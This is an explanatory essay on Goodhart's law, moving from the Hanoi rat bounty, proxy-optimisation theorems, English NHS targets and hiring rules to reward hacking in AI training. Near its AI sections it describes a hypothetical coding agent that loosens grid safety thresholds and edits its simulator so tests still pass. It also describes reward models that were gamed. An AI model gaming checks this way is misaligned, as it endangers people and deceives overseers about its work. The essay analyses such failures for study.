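The adversarial effect occurs only when other people have goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, describe a similar scheme in Hanoi in 1902. French officials, afraid of bubonic plague, paid for each dead rat and later one cent for each tail. Residents handed in thousands of tails. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had released them to breed. Some people also farmed rats. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

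People can also exploit a proxy even when they aren't rewarded for raising it. Suppose an employer wants to hire for ability, but its interview score is ability plus confidence. A recruitment agency earns a different fee for each candidate, and it puts forward those for whom fee multiplied by confidence is highest. Even if fees and confidence are unrelated in the population at large, the employer will hire many candidates who earn the agency high fees.

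John and colleagues suggest a simpler division. Regressional and extremal effects are errors of inference about a world that stays the same, while causal and adversarial effects are problems of control, in which using the proxy changes the world. The division is helpful, but it doesn't show how bad the result will be. The fever drug and the rat bounty are both problems of control, but the drug may do the patient no harm, while the bounty left Hanoi with more rats.

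### Limited resources and omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general explanation of the harm, based on scarcity. It describes the world as a list of features that people value, such as a website's revenue and its users' well-being. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a floor below which it cannot go. People give a machine a proxy that counts only some of the features, like the partial proxies among the planners' measures, and the machine raises that proxy as far as the resources allow.

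Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, so the process would not have settled. The argument doesn't depend on how the machine searches or on any wish to cheat.

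Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the goal is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best possible result is 5 of each, a total of 20. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no amount can go below zero, maximizing the proxy produces about 7.1 of each and no diversity or well-being, a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, the goal rose at first, levelled off and then fell, whichever two features the proxy included.

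They acknowledge that it isn't always a loss when an omitted feature falls to its floor. Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Suppose that *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the goal is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. A unit of *y* adds twice as much to the goal as a unit of *x* and counts the same toward the limit, so the best plan is to set *y* to 5 and *x* to 0. Maximizing the proxy leads to the same plan, so omitting *x* does no harm.

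Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since the more revenue a site already has, the less another unit is worth relative to the resources needed to get it. Under this condition, fully optimizing the proxy will push the goal below any given level, however terrible, if the minimum of some omitted feature is low enough. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), put it more plainly, saying that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

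The recommendation example has a milder outcome than the one this theorem describes. Because the constraint adds up squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The system therefore doesn't push diversity below zero, and the total never ends below 14.1.

### A worked case with two features

The philosopher Neth gives a simple example in which the goal is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*. Neither can be negative, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either takes twice as many resources as the one before. The goal is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so people use happiness alone as the proxy.

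Suppose the world starts with 3 of each. That takes 8 + 8 = 16 resources and leaves 4 spare. In the table, we assume that people use the spare resources before they sacrifice beauty.

| Stage | Happiness (*x*) | Beauty (*y*) | Goal (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
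| Beauty cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy rises at every stage, but the goal rises only at first and ends well below where it started. The last step is the worst trade, because it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 of happiness.

If the world starts with 2 of each, the goal begins at 4, rises to 6 as people use spare resources to raise happiness to 4, and then follows the same path down to 4.25. Anyone who compared only the beginning with the end would call the proxy a success, but stopping at 6 would have produced a gain about eight times as large.

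Neth uses this second starting point to show that compactness is too weak a condition to explain harm. The example satisfies the condition, yet fully optimizing the measure leaves people slightly better off than before, because beauty cannot fall below zero. The theorem covers this case only if we suppose that the minimum might have been lower.

He also argues that compactness is too strong, since it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose people score the goal from 0 to 1, with a higher score for a larger *x* + *y*. This scale ranks every state as before, and maximizing happiness still destroys beauty. But no state can score below 0, however far the features fall, so the requirement that every extreme change be either infeasible or bad enough no longer holds. A condition that depends on the choice of scale can't explain the damage.

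He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance holds when every feasible state that is best for the goal keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. Full pressure on the proxy drives all the omitted features to their floors, so it cannot then reach the best result. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present one. Full pressure must then leave people worse off than they are today.

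Both starts in the example satisfy Minimal Balance. Only the start with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance, because it scores 6, more than the 4.25 scored by the best state without any beauty. The other start scores 4. In this example, whether a target does harm depends on how good things were before anyone set it.

These conditions are easier to apply than compactness. Actual Balance requires only a judgement that one state is better than another, and Minimal Balance requires only some idea of the best state. Neither needs a numerical scale for the goal, which people rarely have for something like a lively square. Whyte's claim that a popular plaza needs seating works in much the same way. If every plaza without seats, however large, is worse than the one a city already has, then a rule that rewards only area will make the plaza worse if the owner pursues it far enough.

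Neth also measures the loss, so it can be compared with what people would give up to avoid it. Ideal proxy loss is the best possible value of the goal minus the value that full pressure on the proxy produces, here 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4. Actual proxy loss replaces the best possible value with the starting value, which gives 1.75 for the first start and −0.25 for the second. If people could measure and pursue the goal itself by giving up the equivalent of 1 unit of value, they should do so, but at 3 units they would do better to keep the proxy.

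### Very capable optimisers

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a highly capable AI system with a fixed proxy does worse than a system that knows nothing. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. If the robot is superintelligent and pursues an arbitrary objective, it may use its competence to rearrange the world for a high score, with results nobody wants.

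A more realistic example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is scored on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so the tests still pass. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A factory would get a similar result if it rewarded its crew for fewer shutdowns and let them raise the compressor's 150 F limit.

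People can correct either of those faults once they notice it. Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to exclude in advance, and they prove a lower limit on how much information about the goal a safe proxy must contain. On a scale from 0 to 1, let *v* be the lowest acceptable performance and *q* roughly the performance that comes from pursuing an arbitrary objective. Let *p* be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The proxy then needs at least this many bits:

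(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*q*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *q*))]

If *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the bracket comes to about 2.3 and the minimum to about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only with far more extreme values, which Marklund and colleagues think are realistic. For the coding agent, they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe plan would have to list millions or billions of alternatives in case some could not be achieved.

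The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People do learn from similar cases, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that share a value. They argue that the requirement stays as large, but their argument assumes that a whole cluster is no easier to bring about than any one outcome in it. This assumption is hard to believe for a cluster such as "the lights stay on". Their mathematics makes the worry precise, but how large the danger is depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

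They also show that limited pressure can be better than none. However little information a proxy can use, some proxy under some moderate level of pressure improves on the best uninformed behaviour, as long as the uninformed options are not all equally good. The proof gives no method for finding that level in a real system.

### Rare, large errors

The hiring test did no harm because luck followed a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare. Errors that follow other distributions can do harm. Suppose a million applicants have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a test measures ability almost perfectly, except that a misplaced decimal point adds 10 to the scores of 100 people, whatever their ability. The average ability is 0.95 among the top 100,000 scorers, 0.99 among the top 10,000, and 0.95 again among the top 1,000. It is only 0.5 among the top 100, who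 are all there because of the misplaced decimal point.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error, and select a smaller and smaller top fraction of options by M. They prove that the effect on the goal depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call the Goodhart effect weak if further selection becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful, so that proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the remaining options.

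Several of their cases are benign as long as the error is independent of the goal. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the proxy and the goal shrinks very slowly among the top scorers. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, the proxy becomes more reliable at the top, because a huge score probably reflects a huge achievement. In an intermediate case, which is also harmless, the goal has fixed limits and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than a normal one. The goal then climbs to a plateau and stays there, at nearly 99% of the maximum in their example.

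Selecting too strictly can harm the goal when the measure's error follows a power law, meaning that larger errors become rarer only gradually. If the goal also has fixed limits, stricter selection raises the expected value of the goal to a peak and then lowers it, as it did with the misplaced decimal points. The expected value falls to the average of an unselected group, but not below it. An employer who selects too strictly therefore loses the benefit of the test, but does no worse than one who hires at random.

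El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that when errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller fraction than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. That fraction is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Yet the first hiring test had a correlation of only 0.71, and choosing the best of a thousand worked well. The correlation across all candidates is therefore poor evidence about the few at the top, unless one also knows how the largest errors behave.

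A measure's errors often depend on how well an option meets the goal, though. A failing company may have more reason to inflate its accounts than a healthy one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options are the most likely to get an enormously inflated score, although the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. As selection on the score gets stricter, the selected options get worse, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

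Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence further and define the terms by what happens to the goal. An effect is benign if the correlation disappears but the goal still goes to its maximum, weak if the goal stays some way below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. The misplaced decimal points are a weak case by these definitions, but such harmful selection would be strong in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier usage.

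When goal and error are both normal, dependence between them doesn't make the effect harmful. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately

*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

For the first hiring test, *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, so the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that the covariance between proxy and goal, *a* + *c*, is positive. So if the goal and the error are normally distributed, and the proxy is positively correlated with the goal before selection, stricter selection keeps improving the goal.

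Their other case has an exponential goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is small. The expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, roughly as 1/*m*ᵇ⁻¹, where *b* now stands for the shape of the error's tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if *b* is 3, and to about a sixteenth if *b* is 5, which makes extreme errors rarer. The goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer because, in this example, an error must come with a very low goal to be very large, and that link is tighter when large errors are rarer. Although this is only one example, it shows that the tail alone doesn't determine how fast the expected goal falls.

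A proxy's errors can also come to depend on the system's own behaviour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy overestimated how firmly users held their original tastes, giving those tastes the weight of 50 items of content when the true weight was 5. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that was best for the goal scored 56,539 on it, but the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the numbers to make a point and do not offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms.

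### The claim that failure is inherent

John and colleagues make the broadest claim in this literature, that proxy failure is an inherent risk in any system that pursues a goal, including a brain or a population of animals. Such a system can seldom observe its goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, so it ranks its options by a proxy. In their account, a peahen uses a peacock's tail as a sign of healthy offspring, and a brain uses dopamine signals to estimate what is worth doing. Addictive drugs raise those signals without the usual benefit.

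They argue that pressure on the proxy arises under two conditions: rewards or selection must depend on the proxy, and the system must be complex enough to allow ways of raising it that are partly independent of the goal. In Hanoi, catching wild rats served both the proxy and the goal, while breeding rats served only the proxy. Actions that raise only the proxy often seem easier, so people gradually come to favour them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because selection among random variations can lead to the same shortcuts.

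A measure under pressure may remain useful, as the researchers stress in University of Bonn (2023), a plain-language account of the work. Some biological signals are hard to fake because they depend physically on the quality they indicate. Competition can also keep users of a proxy in check, as when a firm that rewards the wrong thing loses business to its rivals. Inflated school grades may still distinguish stronger pupils from weaker ones if everyone's grades rise together.

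In a commentary printed alongside the article, George Ainslie objects to its treatment of the brain. He argues that evolution works too slowly to set a living person's goals, so those goals must come from patterns of reward, and that addiction uses the same reward system as any sensible choice. On this view, an addict's craving doesn't count as a failure merely because it reduces biological fitness. Birth control also reduces fitness, and people are often better off for it. Ainslie would distinguish addiction by how temporary the preference is.

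Jonathan Bartlett argues that without a clear method for identifying a natural system's goal, an investigator can assign one to suit the argument. He also argues that natural selection can't explain where proxies come from, because it only eliminates what doesn't work. He objects that John and colleagues treat natural selection as if it were the same as a person's deliberate choice of action.

Bartlett's worry about goals is more serious for the general theory. If a peacock's tail becomes a worse sign of health, one biologist can call this a proxy failure, and another can say that the tail never had the purpose of signaling health. The worry matters less for public policy, because the officials in Hanoi said what they wanted. The theory is also hard to test, because pressure can explain why a proxy drifts from its goal and some constraint can explain why it doesn't. John and colleagues admit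 that nobody has rigorously tested their hypothesis that complexity makes divergence more likely. They also use "proxy failure" for any divergence, however partial, so their claim is much weaker than the claim that every target eventually does harm.

### Where harm begins

The theorems about omitted features describe the result of optimizing a proxy fully, but they don't show when the harm starts. In Neth's example, which begins with 3 of each feature, the harm starts once happiness passes 3.58, and it starts that late only because people use up the spare resources first. A less efficient process could reduce beauty from the beginning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an extreme case in which a machine raises the proxy slightly by greatly reducing an omitted feature, so progress toward the goal falls immediately.

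A moderate threshold limits the damage. Suppose a rule in Neth's example requires happiness of at least 3.5 and leaves the rest up to people. They can still have 3.12 of beauty, for a total of 6.62, almost the best possible. If the rule requires 4.2, they can have at most 0.70 of beauty, for a total of 4.90. People who started with 3 of each would be worse off under the stricter rule, even if they complied in the best available way.

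To choose between 3.5 and 4.2, the rule's writer must know what beauty is worth and how fast its cost rises. If the score is noisy, the writer must know how the largest errors behave. Both require observing the goal, but people usually adopt a proxy because the goal is hard to observe. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance. They add that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies even the proxy, which adds a second gap to the one between proxy and goal. They think strong failure under heavy optimisation is plausibly the default, and they call for a limit on optimisation.

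Their point about prediction is convincing for a system unlike any that people have observed. The claim about the default is weaker, because not knowing how the errors behave doesn't show whether harmful or benign ones are more common. People can also detect a turning point afterward by checking the goal separately, as researchers have done for some AI systems trained on a score.

It is also unclear how many real cases meet the conditions. The NeurIPS review summary for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper includes a concern about whether its results apply to current real-world settings. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system games the score it is trained or tested on, have been benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. The conditions for catastrophe may be rare, or the systems in those examples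 may not yet have been capable enough to meet them, as Marklund and colleagues' theory would predict.

Even a familiar case like New York's 1961 plaza bonus is hard to classify. Developers pursued area and neglected seating, much as one would expect from the omitted-features theorem. But the bonus also gave the city many new plazas, some of which people used. If the goal is only that people have somewhere pleasant to sit, the bonus resembles Neth's start with 2 of each, in which the proxy brought a small gain when a larger one was possible. If the goal also includes the light and space that the extra office floors took from the streets, the bonus may have left the city worse off than before.

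## What people do when judged by a threshold

New York's 1961 plaza bonus gave developers more floor area for each extra square foot of plaza. Many other rules set a single threshold, and the reward or penalty depends only on whether a result falls above or below it.

An invented exam shows how a threshold affects effort. The pass mark is 50, and each candidate will put in up to 100 extra units of effort to pass. Raising a mark by *d* points takes *d*² units, so each further point is harder than the last. A candidate who would otherwise get 44 needs 36 units to pass and makes the effort, but one who would otherwise get 35 needs 225 and makes no extra effort. Everyone whose mark would have been between 40 and 50 ends up at exactly 50, and nobody else's mark changes. If candidates were willing to put in up to 400 units, those who would otherwise get as little as 30 would also raise their marks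 to 50.

A chart of the marks would have a spike at 50 and a gap just below it, which economists call bunching. Bunching is one of several patterns that thresholds produce, and most of them can also have an innocent cause.

| Response | Pattern in the data | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| People push results just past the line | A spike on the passing side and a dip on the failing side | Rounding to a convenient number |
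| Effort goes to cases near the line | The largest gains are among cases that were slightly short | Those cases may be the easiest to improve |
| People stop once they have passed | Results well above the line stay flat or fall | There may be little room left to improve |
| People split large cases | Many cases just under a size limit, often side by side | Cases of that size may be common anyway |

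People split projects when a rule applies only above a certain size. Suppose a city requires every housing scheme of ten or more homes to sell a fifth of them cheaply, or to pay for the same share elsewhere. The developer makes £50,000 on an ordinary home and loses £60,000 on a cheap one, so a scheme covered by the rule earns an average of 0.8 × £50,000 − 0.2 × £60,000 = £28,000 a home. Nine homes earn £450,000, but ten earn only £280,000, and a scheme covered by the rule needs at least 17 homes to earn more than nine would. On a site with room for 12, the developer will build nine, so the city gets three fewer homes and none of the cheap ones it wanted. On a site with room for 18, a single scheme would earn £504,000, while two schemes of nine would earn £900,000.

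The city's planning records would then contain many schemes of nine homes, very few of 10 to 16, and some pairs of nine-home schemes on neighbouring plots. Records from before the rule would help show how many nine-home schemes to expect without it. AI developers face a similar choice when a planned training run is just above a compute threshold.

### Targets in English health care

From 2001 the government published a yearly star rating for each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. Managers of badly rated organisations risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production planning.

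The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using these departments. Ambulance services had been expected since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only about 40%. The target stayed the same, but in 2002–03 it began to count heavily towards the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

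Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not use England's star ratings. In March 2003, 10% of patients on the waiting list for planned admission in Scotland had waited over a year, compared with 16% in Wales, 22% in Northern Ireland and almost none in England. The four health services differed in other ways too, but a general improvement in medicine would have shortened waits in all of them. An LSE profile of research by Bevan, who works there, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as saying that English waits fell "sharply and steadily".

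Some of the improvement was false. The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, but in some services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped. Inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also had some discretion over which calls to count, and the share of emergencies they logged as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

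There were strong allegations that some services had moved depots from the countryside to towns. An example with invented figures shows how this could help a service meet the target. Suppose a service gets 800 urban calls and 200 rural ones, and reaches 70% of the urban calls and 60% of the rural ones in time. Its overall rate is 68%, which misses the target. If moving its depots raises the urban rate to 90% and cuts the rural rate to 20%, the overall rate rises to 76%, which meets it. More patients get a fast ambulance, but a rural patient's chance of getting one falls by two-thirds.

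To meet a four-hour target, some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Another target required emergency patients to reach a bed within 12 hours, and one hospital met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a major hospital met a target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. According to the hospital's incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher.

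Patient surveys offer a check on the official figures for emergency departments. In 2004–05 the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been. That is a wide gap, even allowing for poor memory. But the survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests at least some of the improvement was real.

Targets can also discourage people from exceeding them. Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a wise director, in a phrase Bevan and Hood quote, "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Setting the same target for everyone removes that reason for holding back, but it lets the best performers slip until they only just pass. English ambulance services tended to reach their 75% target and go little further.

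In the checks that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their figures. The checks covered different targets and were not a systematic audit, so the true extent of gaming is unknown. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how far losses elsewhere had offset it.

### Whether the four-hour target saved lives

A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019), tracked patients' health as well as their waiting times across 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. At the time, hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within four hours. A hospital that missed this target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, roughly twice what it earned from an average patient.

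There was a very large spike in departures just before four hours, but no such spike in data from a major American hospital. Gruber and colleagues grouped the visits into ten-minute bins and fitted a smooth curve to the bins outside a window from 180 to 400 minutes. They used the curve to estimate how many patients would have left at each time inside the window without the target. They chose the end of the window so that the surplus of departures before four hours matched the shortage afterwards.

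By this estimate, the target shortened visits within the window by an average of 21 minutes. Visits that would otherwise have lasted more than four hours but now ended sooner than that were 59 minutes shorter. The target also led doctors to order more tests and to admit about 12% more of the affected patients to a ward. The extra admissions involved little additional treatment, so doctors probably made many of them to meet the target. They still raised the government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

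Yet fewer patients died. Slower patients tend to be sicker, and the target had moved some of them to the faster side of the threshold, so a direct comparison of death rates on each side would have been misleading. Gruber and colleagues instead calculated what the death rate on the faster side would have been if only the mix of patients had changed. The actual death rate within 30 days was 0.4 percentage points lower, a reduction of 14%. Over a year, the reduction was about 3%.

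Shorter waits appear to explain the fall in deaths better than extra admissions do. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. When wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions, but deaths fell by about the same amount.

These results assume that the patients the target sped up were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. If doctors had hurried the healthier ones through, the target would look better than it was. The patients' ages suggest no such selection, and their medical histories were slightly worse than average, which would make the estimate too cautious. More importantly, hospitals kept no systematic records of waits before the target began. The study therefore estimates what would happen if the pressure disappeared but the staff and computer systems remained, not the effect of the whole policy.

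Another study, of more than five million patients in England from 2016 to 2018, found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after they arrived, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*. Crowded hospitals may also give worse care for other reasons, so the waits may not have caused all of these deaths.

The four-hour target probably did good because long waits are dangerous. Even a doctor who admitted a patient only to meet the target still shortened that patient's wait. By contrast, the easiest way to meet the target for new eye patients was to take appointments away from people who were already losing their sight.

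### Pupils near the pass mark

Many American school systems judge schools by the share of pupils who reach a "proficient" score. *Left Behind By Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2007) compares the test scores of fifth graders in Chicago before and after such rules came in. Pupils in the middle of the range gained in reading and mathematics. The academically weakest pupils did not gain in either subject, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Sixth-grade results were similar after an earlier reform in 1996. Neal and Schanzenbach infer that the choice of proficiency standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different abilities.

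A teacher judged by how many pupils reach proficiency might focus on those just below the threshold without any dishonesty. Suppose the proficient score is 50, the teacher has 60 spare hours, and each hour raises one pupil's score by a point. The teacher could use those hours to bring 12 pupils up from 45 to 50, or only two pupils up from 20. The total gain is 60 points either way, so a school judged by its average score would have no reason to prefer one group over the other.

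Whether this is a failure depends on the goal. If pupils who score below 50 can't follow next year's lessons, getting 12 of them up to 50 may well be the best use of the time. If the goal is for every child to learn more, the pass rate doesn't show that some learned nothing extra. Moving the pass mark would not solve this, because a higher mark would shift attention to abler pupils and a lower one to weaker pupils, still at the expense of everyone else.

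### The four-fifths rule

American employers have long used a numeric test for possible discrimination in hiring. For each group, they divide the number of people hired by the number who applied. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the difference counts as evidence of "adverse impact" under federal guidelines. The employer can still defend its selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

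Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold, so the employer fails. It could pass in several ways.

| Change | Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Who gains a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 (fail) | |
| Hire three more women | 60 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 0.80 (pass) | Three women |
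| Hire four fewer men | 56 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.80 (pass) | Nobody |
| Discourage seven women it would have rejected from applying | 60 of 100 | 45 of 93 | 0.81 (pass) | Nobody |

Hiring fewer men leaves four people without jobs and helps no woman. Discouraging applications is harder to notice, because people who never applied do not appear in the records.

With few applicants, chance can decide the result. If an employer hires six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths threshold. Hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.83, which passes. Even a fair employer would often fail. If ten men and ten women apply and each has a 50% chance of getting a job, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 56% of the time. Under the guidelines, a difference based on small numbers may not count if it is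 not statistically significant. A large employer, however, can pass despite a gap that chance could hardly explain. If it hires 600 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women, it passes with a ratio of 0.82.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Its legal standing weakened sharply in June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that one objection was that they "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". The table gives this objection some support, since an employer three hires short can pass by choosing three people because of their group. But the guidelines also let an employer justify its selection method, and an employer that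 dropped a useless test might pass without counting hires by group.

The opinion sets out the executive branch's position and is not a court ruling. Two agencies then removed the guidelines from their regulations. The version that matters most to private employers belongs to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law. According to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on 16 October the commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version. The commission planned to issue the rule in November, to take effect in January 2027. Existing obligations generally continue until then.

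Withdrawing the guidelines does not change the statute behind them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under Title VII, the commission can make binding rules only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so its four-fifths threshold never had the force of law (EEOC, 2026). The statute still allows claims over practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, although the commission does not plan to focus on them (Legal 500, *EEOC Rescinds Criminal History Guidance*, 2026). Employers could therefore lose the four-fifths threshold and still face lawsuits under the vaguer standard it was meant to measure.

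### When the measure becomes the goal

Surrogation is researchers' term for forgetting the difference between a target and the goal behind it. A manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction, for example, may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. This differs from gaming the target, where the manager still knows that the two are different.

One way to tell gaming from surrogation, in which people treat the measure as the goal itself, is to remove the reward, because a manager who was only gaming the measure then has no reason to keep raising it. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term "surrogation", found that managers kept favouring the measure after the incentive had gone, even when they would have earned more by doing something else. Paying people on a single measure made surrogation worse, and paying them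 on several reduced the effect. Managers who had helped select the strategy were also less prone to surrogation, but just taking part in discussions about the strategy did not seem to help.

Surrogation can happen without a pay incentive. In a study by Paul Black and colleagues, managers began to treat a measure as the goal just because they could see it, even though the researchers had told them it mattered no more to their pay than other measures. Jeremiah Bentley found that letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distorted decisions and the change in belief. He suggests that people who act to score well on a measure come to believe in it partly so that their beliefs match their actions.

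These studies are good evidence that a measure can change how people think about a decision, but weaker evidence about the effects of working under a measure for years. A common real-world example is Wells Fargo, an American bank whose staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Tayler and Michael Harris argue that the bank had let its measure of cross-selling (selling extra products to existing customers) replace its strategy of building long-term relationships. That may be true, but staff who feared for their jobs could also have opened the accounts knowing that it was wrong.

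A field study of 27 managers found that some executives deliberately encouraged surrogation by designing displays of performance measures so that the managers below them would adopt the measures as their goals. The lower-level managers thought this improved their performance. Their opinion is weak evidence, but a shift supervisor with a well-chosen measure may do better by concentrating on it than by debating the company's strategy.

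The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues more broadly that metrics can change people's own values, which he calls value capture. As Neth describes it, people replace a complex value with a simplified metric, which distorts what they care about. Someone who wants to be healthy may start counting steps and end up caring about the count. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but replies that proxies can still be useful when the value is too complicated to measure. It is therefore unclear whether proxies are bad overall.

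Neth's reply is a good defence of using a step count, but a weaker one of coming to want steps for their own sake. A person who never exercised may become much healthier by aiming for 10,000 steps a day. But if they come to care only about the count, they will keep walking on an injured knee that they would have rested if they still cared about their health.

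## What AI systems do when trained on a score

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI model on scores. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring method gives each attempt a number, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, it reinforces tricks that earn undeserved high scores as readily as it reinforces good work.

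### From "helpful" to a score

For a goal as vague as "helpful", developers often begin with human comparisons. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, which is easier than giving each a mark out of ten. A human choice for every answer in training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score. If *g* is answer A's score minus answer B's, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

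1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible.

The human choices are a proxy for what helps the user, and the reward model's score is a proxy for those choices. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from MIRI, a research group that campaigns on AI risk, gives an example of each proxy failing. In an early experiment, a simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball, which looked to the human judge like grasping it. More recently, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The models that OpenAI trained on it learned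 to mention goblins, and their answers were then used to train further models.

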